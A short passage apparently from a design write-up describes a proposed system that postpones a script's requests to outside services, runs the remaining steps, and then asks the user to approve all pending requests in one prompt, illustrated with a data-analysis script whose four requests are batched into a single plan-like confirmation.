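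Saved files can't undo requests to outside services, so the proposed system would ask the user before sending them, with one prompt for a group of requests. When a script reached an outside request, the system would postpone it and every step that needed its result, and carry on with the rest. It would prompt the user when nothing else could run. In one example, a data-analysis script with four outside requests would need one prompt instead of four, and the user would see all four together, much like a plan.
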